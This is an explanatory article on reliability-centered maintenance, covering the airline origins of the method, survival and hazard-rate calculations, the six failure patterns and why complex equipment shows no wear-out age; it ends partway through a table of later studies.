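# Reliability-centered maintenance: why most components show no wear-out age, and what that means for inspecting AI systems

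## How airlines came to doubt the fixed overhaul

Reliability-centered maintenance (RCM) is a method for deciding which maintenance tasks a piece of equipment needs and how often mechanics should do them. The analyst first asks what would happen if a part failed, then accepts a task only if it can prevent that failure, or reveal one that nobody had noticed, at a reasonable cost. US airlines and their regulator developed the method over about twenty years, beginning in the late 1950s. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) gave the method its name and first full description. Nowlan and Heap managed maintenance at United Airlines, and the US Department of Defense sponsored the book.

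In the best-known result from this work, 89 percent of the component types United analysed had no wear-out age, meaning no age after which failure became markedly more likely. Such components can still give warning before they fail, although people often assume otherwise. A pump, for example, may be as likely to fail in its first year as in its tenth and still leak for weeks beforehand. This distinction matters for scheduled inspections of both aircraft and AI systems.

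### The belief in a right overhaul age

RCM replaced fixed-age overhaul, a practice with a reasonable basis. Mechanical parts wear, corrode and crack under repeated load, so an old machine should fail more often than a new one, and rebuilding each part before it gets too old should keep the machine reliable. Zwingelstein (2015), in *Nowlan and Heap's reliability-based maintenance method*, cites a 1930s requirement that airlines overhaul instruments and accessories at "adequate intervals", and he dates the dominance of fixed-age overhaul to before the 1960s.

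By then, according to Nowlan and Heap, maintenance planners assumed that every item had a "right" overhaul time, which experience would eventually reveal and which nobody should exceed in the meantime. They believed that more frequent overhauls would prevent failures and, because they assumed that any failure affected safety, make flying safer.

This was often true of aircraft in the 1930s. A typical light airplane had one piston engine, a fixed propeller, fixed landing gear and no wing flaps. It could fail in only a few ways, and each kind of failure tended to come at about the same age. Later airliners had far more parts that could fail, but their designers duplicated the essential functions, so losing one pump or generator seldom endangered the flight. It was still an open question whether overhaul controlled failure.

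An *item* is any part, component or system that engineers analyse as one unit, such as a fuel pump or a whole engine. A *failure mode* is a particular way an item fails. In the General Electric CF6-6 engine, for example, the rear frame of the compressor can develop cracks that start at its bolt holes. A *functional failure* is the point at which an item no longer does what its operator requires. Defining it takes care because an item may have several functions. Pilots need an airplane's brakes to stop it, slow it gradually, brake one side harder than the other when turning on the ground, and keep the wheels from skidding. The loss of any of these functions is a separate functional failure.

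An *overhaul* traditionally meant taking an item completely apart and remanufacturing it, after which the airline reset its recorded age to zero. In 1959 a Wright R-3350 piston engine was due for overhaul after 1,300 hours of operation, unless it failed sooner. An *age limit*, also called a hard-time limit, is a fixed age at which mechanics overhaul or discard an item whatever its condition. For example, mechanics replaced one turbine disk in the Pratt & Whitney JT9D jet engine after 15,000 flights or 30,000 operating hours, whichever came first. RCM kept such limits for single parts whose failure could be dangerous, and the dispute was over limits on everything else.

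### What the operating records showed

Under the old policy, the first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, an early jet airliner, set overhaul ages for 339 items, in addition to overhauls of the engines and of the whole airplane. The US regulator authorised the programme in 1959. The planners meant to set each limit well below the item's service life, but they had to do so before the airplane had a service record.

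United's analysts later checked how well the planners had guessed overhaul limits. They took the 55 items that mechanics had most often removed early, because of a failure or a suspected one, and plotted each item's removal rate against its original limit. If the planners had guessed well, items with higher removal rates would have had shorter limits. The plot showed very little sign of this pattern for either electronic or non-electronic items.

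Nowlan and Heap add a curve to the plot that marks, for each removal rate, the age that only one unit in ten would reach. The curve assumes that units fail at a constant rate. If that rate is λ per hour, the share of units still working at age *t* is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to a tenth when *t* is about 2.3/λ. With one removal per 1,000 hours, only a tenth of the units would reach 2,300 hours, so few would reach a later overhaul limit. The 55 items were selected as the worst performers, so the plot doesn't show how well the planners did with the rest. But a well-chosen limit should have helped these items most.

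The regulator let the limits rise only slowly, with at least three months between increases and no more than 100 hours added to an engine's limit at a time. To justify an increase, inspectors took apart a few units that had reached the limit and still worked, and judged whether they could have run longer. Their judgements often conflicted with the failure statistics.

The Wright R-3350 was harder for the theory to explain. So many of these engines failed early that few reached the 1,300-hour limit, and raising the limit would therefore change little. Airlines made various changes to the engine's maintenance without any significant gain in reliability, although on the old view some stricter policy should have helped. The regulator came to accept that no feasible overhaul policy would control the failure rate of certain engine types.

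It made one more attempt to steer by the overhaul limit. In August 1960 the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), as the regulator was then called, tied the limit for turbine engines to how often each airline's engines had shut down in flight over the previous three months:

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Change to the overhaul limit |
| --- | --- |
| More than 0.20 | 100 hours shorter |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | None |
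| 0.10 to 0.15 | 100 hours longer |
| Less than 0.10 | 200 hours longer |

The airlines objected strongly. The count included shutdowns caused by accessories outside the basic engine, and it varied widely by chance. Suppose a fleet logs 20,000 engine hours a quarter and has a constant true shutdown rate of 0.15 per 1,000 hours, or three shutdowns a quarter on average. If shutdowns are independent, about one quarter in five will have one shutdown or none, and the airline will earn 200 extra hours. Nearly one quarter in five will have five or more, and the airline will lose 100 hours. The FAA soon dropped the scheme.

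### The 1960 task force and the component trials

Frustration with the R-3350 and the need for a better rule for turbine engines led the FAA and the airlines to form a joint task force in 1960. It set out to find how overhaul policy affected reliability. The resulting FAA/Industry Reliability Program of November 1961 broke with decades of practice by stating that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics".

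In practice, the changes were cautious. Under the new rules, each engine type had a shutdown rate that triggered an alert. An airline that exceeded it had to investigate and act on what it found, but had to shorten the overhaul limit only if the investigation supported doing so. The rules also dropped the three-month wait between extensions, and limits began to rise much faster. Everyone involved still expected to find the right overhaul age for each engine eventually.

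The members of the task force could not agree on what to study after engines, so the FAA let each airline choose. United picked complex mechanical components, which people had considered among the best candidates for fixed overhaul. Its trial began in February 1963 with six items: the cabin compressor, constant-speed drive and freon compressor of the DC-8, and their counterparts on the Boeing 720. (A constant-speed drive keeps an electrical generator turning at a steady rate as engine speed changes.) United removed the age limits on these items. Mechanics took apart a few of the oldest units to look for new kinds of damage while the rest stayed in service.

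United set up the trial to find the optimum overhaul age quickly. The ages of the sample units rose year after year, but the components' reliability did not fall. By 1969 the programme covered 20 items, and few units reached the highest recorded ages without needing a repair so extensive that it reset their age anyway.

Nowlan and Heap acknowledge that engineers were improving the components during the same years, which weakens this evidence. The improvements, they write, more than offset any slight rise in failure rates with age that may have occurred. A steady failure rate therefore does not prove that age had no effect. It does show that United could drop the limits without making the components less reliable, which was the practical question. The airline also had separate statistical analyses of failures by age, which showed no pronounced wear-out in these components.

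Other programmes at United supported the same conclusion. One, begun in 1958 and permanently approved in 1965, freed an item from all overhaul limits if its records showed that its chance of failure did not increase with time since its last workshop visit. By 1969 it covered 277 items, most of them electronic but many mechanical or electromechanical. Another replaced age limits with on-condition inspection, in which mechanics test an item for signs of coming failure and leave it in place if they find none.

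In a third experiment, in 1962, United compared fully overhauled units with units given a "conditional overhaul". In a conditional overhaul, the workshop repaired whatever had failed, dealt with known points of wear, and did only as much further work as the unit needed to meet its performance specification. The only notable difference was that these units had fewer failures soon after they went back into service. Nowlan and Heap give no figures for this in their history, but the result suggests that complete disassembly introduced new faults.

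Under these programmes, United stopped the routine complete disassembly of engines and components in 1972. In 1978 the regulations still required airlines to set "time limitations, or standards for determining time limitations", for overhauls. The second half of that phrase had allowed the FAA to approve the new programmes legally.

### From MSG-1 to the 1978 report

All of this concerned aircraft already in service, but for a new type, planners needed a way to choose tasks before there were any failures to count. By 1965 United had a rudimentary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions that led to a maintenance task or to none. In 1968 a group of airline representatives, the Maintenance Steering Group, turned the approach into a handbook, generally known as MSG-1, for the new Boeing 747. Teams from industry and the FAA used it to pick out first the tasks that safety required and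 those that protected against hidden failures, which the crew would not notice in normal flying. Any other task had to justify its cost.

A revised version, MSG-2, followed in 1970 and was used for the Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed 1011. According to the U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Guide to Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1985), the Army also decided to apply the MSG-2 concept to all its weapon systems, under the name RCM.

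MSG-1 and MSG-2 were short working papers for people experienced in aircraft maintenance, and others found them hard to apply. MSG-2 also gave little guidance on how often to do a task, or what to decide when information was missing. The 1978 report filled these gaps and changed the order of the questions. MSG-2 users had started by evaluating a list of proposed tasks, whereas an RCM analyst first considers the consequences of a functional failure and then looks for a task. When the answer to a question is unknown, RCM provides a cautious default, which the airline revises as it gains experience.

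MSG-3 later replaced MSG-2 for new airliners and is still the working method in 2026. The IMRBPB (2025), a board of aviation regulators, was using revision 2023.1 in May 2025 and planned revision 2025.1 for that year. *IMRBPB Annual Meeting 2026*, a notice from the European regulator EASA, lists a further update among the aims of the May 2026 meeting. The SAE standard JA1011 sets out what a process in any industry must contain to count as RCM.

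### The reported savings

The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled 339 items for overhaul, compared with seven in the first programme for the larger DC-10 and eight for the Boeing 747. The turbine engine was among the items that no longer had an overhaul limit. This change alone more than halved the number of spare engines United needed to cover for those in the workshop, when a large engine cost more than $1 million.

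The second comparison is of airframe inspections. Airlines start a new type with short gaps between major structural inspections and lengthen them as results come in. United spent 66,000 man-hours on these inspections of the 747 before reaching an interval of 20,000 flying hours, compared with over 4 million for the earlier DC-8, a smaller and simpler airplane. Popular accounts sometimes misreport these totals, as when AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* presents them as the labour each aircraft needed during its first 20,000 hours of operation.

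These are United's own figures, reported by Nowlan and Heap, two of its managers who had helped create the method. They say the savings came with no loss of reliability, but the comparison between the aircraft does not isolate the effect of maintenance policy. The 747 and the DC-10 were later designs, and United already had years of jet experience when it adopted them. Nowlan and Heap acknowledge elsewhere in the book that older designs may contain more assemblies that wear out, so better design may account for some of the drop from 339 items to seven. United's trials on aircraft already in service are better evidence, because the airline removed the limits from components it was already flying.

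## The chance of failure at each age, and the six patterns

United's component trials showed that the airline could drop certain overhaul limits without losing reliability. To judge which other items could do without a limit, its analysts had to measure how an item's chance of failure changes with age. Neither an item's average life nor its overall failure rate measures this.

### Why an average life is not enough

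United followed 50 newly installed Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7 jet engines through their first 2,000 operating hours. Twenty-one failed, the first after 4 hours and the last after 1,986, and the other 29 were still running at the end. Nowlan and Heap use this sample to distinguish two averages that are easy to confuse.

The average age at failure includes only the engines that failed. Those 21 engines had run for a total of 18,076 hours, so the average was 18,076/21, or about 861 hours. The *mean time between failures* is the total hours run by all the engines, failed or not, divided by the number of failures. The 29 survivors added 58,000 hours, for a total of 76,076, so the mean time between failures was 76,076/21, or about 3,622 hours.

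The average age at failure, 861 hours, is low because the test stopped at 2,000 hours. In a longer test, more engines would have failed at higher ages and raised the average, while the mean time between failures would have changed much less. The two figures would agree only once all 50 engines had failed. The mean time between failures, 3,622 hours, is longer than any engine in the test had run, though it looks like a typical lifespan.

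We need the individual failure ages to tell whether the engines became more likely to fail as they aged, because neither average shows this. Fourteen of the 50 engines, or 28 percent, failed in the first 1,000 hours. Seven of the remaining 36, or 19 percent, failed in the second 1,000 hours. The chance of failure did not rise over this period, and with only 21 failures the apparent fall could easily be luck.

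A high failure rate is not evidence of wear-out either. An item can fail often at every age, and then overhauling it at a fixed age will not help. Nowlan and Heap describe a common dispute in which an engineer sees an item fail often, assumes that it must be wearing out, and asks for a scheduled overhaul. They also list six things someone might mean by saying that an engine has a "life" of 2,000 hours, including that no engine fails earlier, that half of them do, that the average age of the failed engines is 2,000 hours, or that mechanics have to replace one part inside at that age. They conclude that the statement has no meaning unless it includes a probability of survival.

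### Survival, density and conditional probability

United also analysed the JT8D-7 engines on its Boeing 737s from May to July 1974, when they ran for 58,432 hours in total. Age here means hours since the engine last left the workshop, not since manufacture.

The *probability of survival*, S(t), is the chance that an engine reaches age *t* without failing. It was .692 at 1,000 hours and .639 at 1,200 hours.

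The *probability density of failure* is the chance that an engine fresh from the workshop will fail during some particular later interval. For an interval of length *d* starting at age *t*, it is

S(t) − S(t + d)

For the interval from 1,000 to 1,200 hours this gives .692 − .639 = .053. Of every 100 engines that enter service, about five fail in that interval.

The *conditional probability of failure* is the chance that an engine which has already reached the start of the interval will fail before the end of it:

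[S(t) − S(t + d)] / S(t)

This gives .053/.692 = .077. An engine that has survived to 1,000 hours has a 7.7 percent chance of failing in the next 200.

Only the conditional probability shows the effect of age. Suppose 10 percent of the surviving units fail in every interval, however old they are. Of 100 units, ten fail in the first interval, nine in the second and about eight in the third. The density falls because fewer units are left, even though the survivors are no more reliable than before.

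As the interval shrinks, the conditional probability per hour approaches the *hazard rate*, h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), where S′(t) is the slope of the survival curve. When the hazard rate is a constant λ, the survival curve is e^(−λt), and the conditional probability over any interval of length *d* is 1 − e^(−λd). This probability doesn't depend on age, so a unit that has run for years and still works is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one.

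Wear-out is a marked rise in this conditional probability. It is a statistical property of many units and can occur without any change that a mechanic could see. Nowlan and Heap also report many cases of the opposite, in which items that inspectors had judged too worn to last stayed in service with no age limit and their failure rates did not increase.

Even severe visible damage may not call for an age limit. On some DC-8s, mechanics had gone up to 17,000 hours without lubricating the bearings in the elevator, the hinged tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. Many bearings had corroded so badly that they were difficult or impossible to turn by hand, and one group at United wanted to remove every old bearing immediately. But the designers had allowed for a seized bearing, and airplanes with deteriorated bearings handled normally in flight tests. United lubricated the bearings more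 often and scheduled inspections of the older ones, but did not impose an age limit.

### From thirty failures to a curve

To find the conditional probability of failure at each age, the analysts divided the 737 engines' ages into 200-hour intervals. They counted each engine's passage through an interval as one trial, ending in survival or failure. An engine that was studied for only part of an interval and did not fail counted as half a trial. They then divided failures by trials to get the conditional probability for each interval.

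The raw results were uneven. Two engines failed in 25 trials between 800 and 1,000 hours (.080), one in 17 trials over the next 200 hours (.059), and none in 28 trials over the 400 hours after that. Variation like this is mostly chance, so the analysts plotted running totals and drew a smooth curve through them by hand. The .077 in the worked example comes from a smoothed curve.

The whole study contained 30 failures, and how an analyst groups them affects the shape that appears:

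| Age since workshop visit | Failures | Failures per 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Four groups** | | |
| 0 to 400 hours | 7 | 0.44 |
| 400 to 800 hours | 5 | 0.36 |
| 800 to 1,600 hours | 3 | 0.22 |
| 1,600 to 5,200 hours | 15 | 1.01 |
| **Three groups** | | |
| 0 to 400 hours | 7 | 0.44 |
| 400 to 1,200 hours | 8 | 0.37 |
| 1,200 to 5,200 hours | 15 | 0.73 |

The failure rate halves and then more than quadruples with four groups, but dips slightly and then doubles with three. Nowlan and Heap prefer a smooth curve, which starts at 0.50 failures per 1,000 hours just after a workshop visit, falls to 0.36 at 600 hours and returns to 0.49 by 1,600 hours. They show that three ways of drawing the curve give similar results. They mark it as uncertain beyond 2,600 hours, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only five of the 30 failures came later than that. They advise basing any such study on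 at least 20 failures.

### What an age limit would do to this engine

An age limit prevents failures only if units become more likely to fail as they get older, and only if enough of them survive to reach the limit. The survival curve contains what we need to calculate the result. With a limit at age *L*, each engine runs until it fails or reaches *L*. The chance that it fails first is 1 − S(L), and its average running time is the area under the survival curve up to *L*. The failure rate is therefore

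[1 − S(L)] / ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt

With a limit of 1,000 hours, 30.8 percent of engines fail before reaching it and the average run is 838 hours, so there are 0.37 failures per 1,000 hours. With no limit, engines run an average of 1,811 hours before failing, or 0.55 failures per 1,000 hours.

Nowlan and Heap calculate what this means over 1 million engine hours, comparing a 2,000-hour limit with no limit. The other two rows below are calculated the same way from their survival figures, with each entry rounded separately.

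| Age limit | Engines that reach it | Average run | Failures | Working engines removed | All workshop visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 hours | 69% | 838 hours | 368 | 826 | 1,193 |
| 2,000 hours | 42% | 1,393 hours | 416 | 302 | 718 |
| 3,000 hours | 18% | 1,685 hours | 487 | 106 | 593 |
| None | – | 1,811 hours | 552 | 0 | 552 |

The 2,000-hour limit prevents about 136 failures, a quarter of the total. It also takes 302 working engines out of service, so the workshop receives 166 more engines than it would with no limit. Counting only direct costs, the limit saves money only if a scheduled overhaul costs less than about 45 percent (136/302) as much as repairing a failed engine. For a 1,000-hour limit, the threshold is about 22 percent. If a failure also delays flights, preventing it saves more than the repair bill, and a limit could save money even when overhauls cost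 more than these thresholds.

The calculation assumes that repaired and overhauled engines perform equally well and that both restart from age zero. It also shows that the overall failure rate can rise much less than the chance of failure near the age limit. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 hours increases the conditional probability of failure in the last 200 hours before the limit from .075 to .114, or by about half. The overall failure rate rises by only about 13 percent, because many engines fail before they reach the riskier ages.

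For an item with a constant hazard rate λ, the area under the survival curve up to an overhaul age limit *L* is (1 − e^(−λL))/λ. Dividing the fraction of units that fail before the limit, 1 − e^(−λL), by this area gives a failure rate of λ for any *L*. The limit therefore prevents no failures and sends working units to the workshop. If the item also has infant mortality, a raised chance of failure just after manufacture or overhaul, the limit does harm because each overhaul puts a unit that had survived its riskiest period back into it.

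### The six patterns

While United was rapidly extending its overhaul limits, its analysts drew curves like this for many components, to check that the longer limits were not reducing reliability. The curves fell into six basic shapes, which Nowlan and Heap label A to F:

| Pattern | Conditional probability of failure as the item ages | Share of item types | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | High at first, then low and fairly steady, then a marked rise | 4% | Simple items such as tires and brake pads (A or B) |
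| B | Steady or slowly rising, then a marked rise | 2% | Aircraft piston engines |
| C | Gradual rise with no identifiable wear-out age | 5% | Aircraft turbine engines |
| D | Low when new or just out of the workshop, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% | None named |
| E | Constant at all ages | 14% | Complex items with no dominant failure mode |
| F | High at first, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% | Electronic equipment |

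Nowlan and Heap's text gives 4 percent for pattern A, 6 percent for A and B together, 5 percent for C, and 89 percent for the other three. The split of that 89 percent into 7, 14 and 68 percent matches the list in Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy*. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) assigns the letters to the curves in a different order and calls pattern A "Type E", so the same letter can mean different patterns in different sources.

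Pattern A is the "bathtub curve", which many engineers had thought was typical of equipment in general. It accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of the equipment sampled in United's study and two others, according to *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data and Development of Age and Reliability Profiles*.

Three headline figures come from this table:

- **6 percent** of item types (A and B) had pronounced wear-out.
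- **11 percent** (A, B and C) might benefit from an age limit.
- **89 percent** (D, E and F) had no wear-out zone, and Nowlan and Heap say that they could not benefit from one.

The 11 percent is an upper bound. Nowlan and Heap expect a limit to be useful for only a very few of the items in pattern C, and only where it saves money. Their example of this pattern is the turbine engine. A 2,000-hour limit on one turbine engine, the JT8D-7, prevents a quarter of the failures but may still not be worth the cost. Items in patterns A and B benefit only if many units survive until wear-out begins. Piston engines are the example for pattern B, but few Wright R-3350 piston engines reached their overhaul limit.

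The 89 percent also leaves out pattern C, which has no identifiable wear-out age and would bring the total to 94 percent. Nowlan and Heap count it separately because its chance of failure keeps rising with age, so an age limit could in principle reduce failures.

The claim that the 89 percent "cannot benefit" is strictly true of items with a constant chance of failure, but for pattern D it is only a practical judgement. Pattern D items are least likely to fail when they have just left the workshop. If mechanics could restore that condition every time, very frequent overhauls would reduce failures. But the low-risk period is short, so the airline would be overhauling these items almost continually.

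Sorting the curves took judgement too. If an analyst joins the JT8D-7's data points with three straight lines, the failure rate nearly triples at 1,800 hours, and the result could be classed as a bathtub curve. Nowlan and Heap think it highly unlikely that the real chance of failure jumps like that, and they draw a smooth curve that rises gradually. For this engine, the choice of curve affects only whether it belongs to the 6 percent or the 5 percent. An item with fewer recorded failures could be harder to classify.

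### What the percentages count

The table gives the shares of the item types that United analysed. A type of fuel pump used on every airplane in the fleet counts once, regardless of how many are installed or how often they fail.

The figures are percentages of types of item, but people often misread them as percentages of failures. Accendo Reliability writes that infant mortality "accounts for approximately 68% of failures". NASA describes the figures as percentages of equipment, but two pages later it says that random failures make up 77 to 92 percent of "total failures" in United's study and two others. Suppose an airline has 100 types of item. Ninety-four have no wear-out age, and each type fails once a year across the fleet. The other six wear out, and each fails 100 times a year. Those six types cause 600 of the 694 failures, or 86 percent. The report lists tires and brake pads among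 the items that wear out, and airlines replace many of both.

The shares also aren't weighted by danger, so an item whose failure could destroy the airplane counts the same as a reading light. Nowlan and Heap associate patterns A and B with "all parts of the airplane structure", along with tires, brake pads, piston-engine cylinders and the compressor blades of turbine engines. An airliner's structure has thousands of parts, so if United had counted each one as a type of item, the share that wears out would presumably have been far above 6 percent. The 89 percent figure is therefore no reason to expect a wing to stay in service indefinitely.

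The most dangerous failures could hardly appear in this kind of analysis, because a curve needs data from many failures. Nowlan and Heap acknowledge that engineers have to act after the first catastrophic failure or the first few, so the data never accumulate. For a part such as a turbine disk, the manufacturer runs tests to find the average age at failure, then divides it by a large safety factor, sometimes three or four, to set the age limit. Nowlan and Heap recommend the statistical method mainly for a middle range of failures, which are not very serious individually but have a serious total cost.

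The book doesn't say how many types of item United analysed, how the analysts chose them, or how many failures each curve is based on, and readers need all three to judge the 89 percent. If the 20-failure rule applied throughout, items that seldom fail would be missing. The book also gives no margin of error, and nobody can calculate one without the number of items. On timing, it says only that the analyses took place over a number of years, while NASA labels the figures "UAL 1968", a decade before the book appeared. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* rightly warns that the figures describe United's items and are not averages for industry.

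The chart of the six patterns also has no time scale, as Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette point out in Reliabilityweb's *Questioning machine repair*. A flat curve can cover only the ages units had reached when the analysts drew it. An item that shows no wear-out in its first 5,000 hours might still wear out at 20,000, and the chart does not show how far United's records extended for any item.

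## Why complex equipment shows no wear-out age, and where the finding fails

Metal parts wear and crack, so it is surprising that United found no wear-out age in 89 percent of the item types it analysed. Sometimes the parts do not age. In other cases they do, but the record for the whole item does not show it, so an age limit on one part may still be worthwhile.

### Many parts with different lifetimes

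Nowlan and Heap distinguish simple items, which have one or very few failure modes, from complex items, which have many. Simple items often become less reliable as they age, while complex items show little or no change in reliability with age unless one failure mode dominates.

A pump's seal might tend to fail at about 2,000 hours, its bearing at 5,000 and its motor winding at 9,000. Each part has its own wear-out age, but the pump's failures are spread over the whole period. Repairs also leave the pump with parts of different ages. After 10,000 hours it may have a nearly new seal and a half-worn bearing, so the pump's age is a poor guide to what will fail next.

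With enough parts, the failure rate of the whole machine becomes almost constant. Drenick proved this in 1960, and Collins and Huzurbazar (2014), in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, restate the proof and its conditions. Take a machine with *n* parts that stops when any one of them fails, and suppose mechanics immediately replace the failed part with a new one. If part *i* fails λᵢ times per hour on average, the machine fails at a total rate of

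Λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

As *n* grows, the chance that the machine runs for another *t* hours without a failure approaches e^(−Λt), the survival curve of an item with a constant hazard rate. This happens almost regardless of how the individual parts age.

The proof assumes that parts fail independently, repairs take negligible time, and no part accounts for more than a negligible share of failures. The machine must also have been running long enough for its parts to reach a steady mixture of ages. Another condition limits how quickly brand-new parts can fail, but all commonly used lifetime distributions satisfy it.

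An extreme case shows how strong the effect is. Suppose every part lasts exactly 10,000 hours, and the parts' present ages are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 hours. Each part lasts another *t* hours with probability 1 − t/10,000, so a machine with *n* parts runs that long without a failure with probability (1 − t/10,000)ⁿ. The machine fails every 10,000/n hours on average. The table gives the chance of failure in each successive period of that length, assuming the machine has survived the earlier ones.

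| Number of parts | Length of each period | First period | Second period | Third period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 hours | 65.1% | 69.2% | 73.7% |
| 100 | 100 hours | 63.4% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Constant hazard rate | One average gap between failures | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

With 100 parts the chance of failure hardly changes, although every part has an exact wear-out age. Real parts have more variable lifetimes, which helps to even out the failures. In Collins and Huzurbazar's simulations, the constant-rate pattern was already evident with ten parts when all the lifetimes came from one family of distributions, but it took more parts when they mixed three families. They also simulated 1,000 pipe elements in a nuclear power plant. The failures of the whole system plausibly followed a constant rate, although those of a single element did not. *Failure time distributions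 for complex equipment*, a later paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests that a system may behave more simply as engineers add components.

Age limits can still be useful for parts inside the machine. In the example, replacing each part at 9,999 hours would prevent every failure. Collins and Huzurbazar point out that "failure rate" is ambiguous for repairable equipment. It can mean how often a machine under continual repair breaks down, or the hazard rate of a unit since it was last as good as new. If the hazard rate is constant, renewing the unit at a fixed age would prevent no failures, but a constant breakdown rate doesn't show whether renewing the parts would help.

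United measured a unit's age from its last workshop visit, so the curves depend on what the workshop did. If the workshop renewed every part, the curve shows how the unit ages. If it repaired only what had failed, the unit returned to service with a mix of old and new parts, and the curve could be flat for the reason Drenick gave. United had stopped routine complete disassembly in 1972, two years before it studied the JT8D-7 engine, so those engines presumably contained parts of mixed ages.

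A new machine is furthest from Drenick's steady state because all its parts are the same age. If each part lasted exactly 10,000 hours, they would all fail together, and so would all their replacements. Variation in lifetimes eventually spreads the failures out, but slowly. If lifetimes averaged 10,000 hours with a standard deviation of 1,000, the times of the parts' ninth failures would still have a standard deviation of only 3,000 hours, less than a third of an average lifetime. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* objects to the usual reliance on Drenick's result because equipment often does not last long enough to reach the steady state.

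### Sudden stress

An item may also fail because something overloads it. A voltage surge can destroy a sound circuit board, and a stone can break a new compressor blade. Suppose surges arrive at random at an average rate of μ per hour, and each has a probability *p* of destroying the board. If *p* is the same at every age, the board has a constant hazard rate of μp. With an average of one surge per 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of destruction, the hazard rate is one failure per 10,000 hours, whether the board is old or new.

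*Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* describes this as a common reason for assuming that electronic components fail at a constant rate. Unlike Drenick's result, it applies to a single part and needs no mixture of ages, but it depends on *p* staying constant. If insulation deteriorates so that the same surge is more likely to destroy an old board, the hazard rate rises with age even though surges still arrive at random.

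Moore and Plucknette blame human error for the vast majority of random failures. They point out that a bearing fails early if someone forgets to lubricate it and carries extra load if it is misaligned. They offer no data for their estimate. Where they are right, training mechanics would prevent more failures than any replacement schedule.

### Faults introduced by maintenance

Maintenance can make equipment more likely to fail. The classic evidence comes from two British squadrons of Liberator bombers at Ballykelly, Northern Ireland. In July 1943 they had about 40 aircraft, but only about 20 were ready to fly at any time. The geneticist C. H. Waddington and his operational research team examined the maintenance records to find out why.

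*The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) plots Waddington's figures for repairs against flying hours since the last scheduled maintenance. Repairs jumped just after maintenance and then fell, settling at about six per 10 flying hours by the time the next maintenance was due. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives the scheduled interval as 50 hours. Waddington concluded that the inspections were doing "positive harm" to aircraft that had been working reasonably well. He also saw no rise in breakdowns after 40 to 50 hours, when wear-out would have begun if the interval had been right.

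The RAF then lengthened the intervals and made other changes. According to Ignizio, the effective size of the Coastal Command fleet grew by more than 60 percent. That figure does not measure the harm from inspections alone, because the team also recommended changes to the list of parts to inspect, the allocation of mechanics and the written instructions. The jump in repairs just after maintenance is more direct evidence of that harm, but either careless work or faulty replacement parts could have caused it.

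Sherwin (1979), in *Reliability Applied to Maintenance*, looked for the same problem in industry. He studied a chemical plant for three years and also analysed records from hospital sterilisers, a petrochemical plant and a paper mill. If an item has a constant hazard rate, the standard deviation of the times between its failures equals their mean. Sherwin often found a larger standard deviation, which happens when many short intervals are mixed with a few long ones. After watching mechanics at work, he attributed the short intervals to poor workmanship and poor parts. He also showed that a very small proportion of early failures is enough to produce this pattern.

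Sherwin collected data at the chemical plant and the hospital before and after a change in maintenance policy, which should have tested the explanation. But managers rejected some of his recommendations, in particular that someone inspect each repair before the mechanics closed up the machine. He calls the evidence "somewhat inconclusive" for this reason.

Some maintenance managers Sherwin met went further and argued for leaving a machine alone until it failed. Sherwin disagreed. Training and supervision can prevent many of the faults that mechanics introduce, and he thought mechanics were more likely to introduce them under the pressure of a breakdown than during planned work.

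Heavy maintenance can also help. *The Effects of Large-Scale Maintenance Actions*, from the US Congressional Budget Office, covers six fleets of Air Force aircraft after major work done since the mid-1990s. In most cases, the aircraft were available more of the time afterwards than analysts would have expected without the work. Availability is a different measure from the failure rate, and such work includes new engines and structural upgrades, which can improve an aircraft beyond its earlier condition. Even so, these results are a reason not to extend Waddington's result from a routine 50-hour inspection to every kind of overhaul.

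### Good and bad units counted together

A falling failure rate can appear even when no unit becomes more reliable. Frank Proschan showed this in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963), using failure records for the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. Each airplane's failures were consistent with a constant rate, but that rate differed between airplanes. When he pooled the records, the failure rate appeared to fall with time since the last failure.

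The reason is that bad units drop out first. Suppose half of a batch have a constant hazard rate of 10 failures per 1,000 hours and the other half have a rate of 1. If the two rates per hour are *a* and *b*, the rate for the whole batch at age *t* is

h(t) = [a·e^(−at) + b·e^(−bt)] / [e^(−at) + e^(−bt)]

This gives a failure rate of 5.5 per 1,000 hours at the start, 3.6 after 100 hours and 1.6 after 300 hours, when only about 6 percent of the surviving units are bad. An analyst who didn't know about the two groups would mistake the falling rate for infant mortality in every unit.

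This makes it harder to explain pattern F, the early peak in failures that United found in 68 percent of its item types. Either careless overhauls or a minority of bad units could produce such a curve, and we can't tell which from the curve alone. If overhauls are the cause, the airline should do fewer of them or do them better. If some units are bad, it should test each one before installing it or get rid of those that keep failing.

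Mixing weak and strong units can also hide wear-out. If the surviving units are ageing while the weak ones drop out, the two effects on the failure rate may cancel and leave a curve that looks flat.

### Later studies of aircraft and ships

Three later studies sorted equipment into the same six patterns. Broberg (1973) studied aircraft, and the US Navy published a study of surface-ship components in 1982. The Navy's submarine maintenance-planning office began producing age-reliability curves in 1998 and analysed 52 types of submarine component about three years later. Tim Allen, who worked there, reports the results in *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, published by Reliabilityweb.

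| Study | Equipment | Marked wear-out (A or B) | Gradual rise (C) | No wear-out (D, E or F) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United | Airliners | 6% | 5% | 89% |
| Broberg, 1973 | Aircraft | 8% including pattern C | Counted with A and B | 92% |
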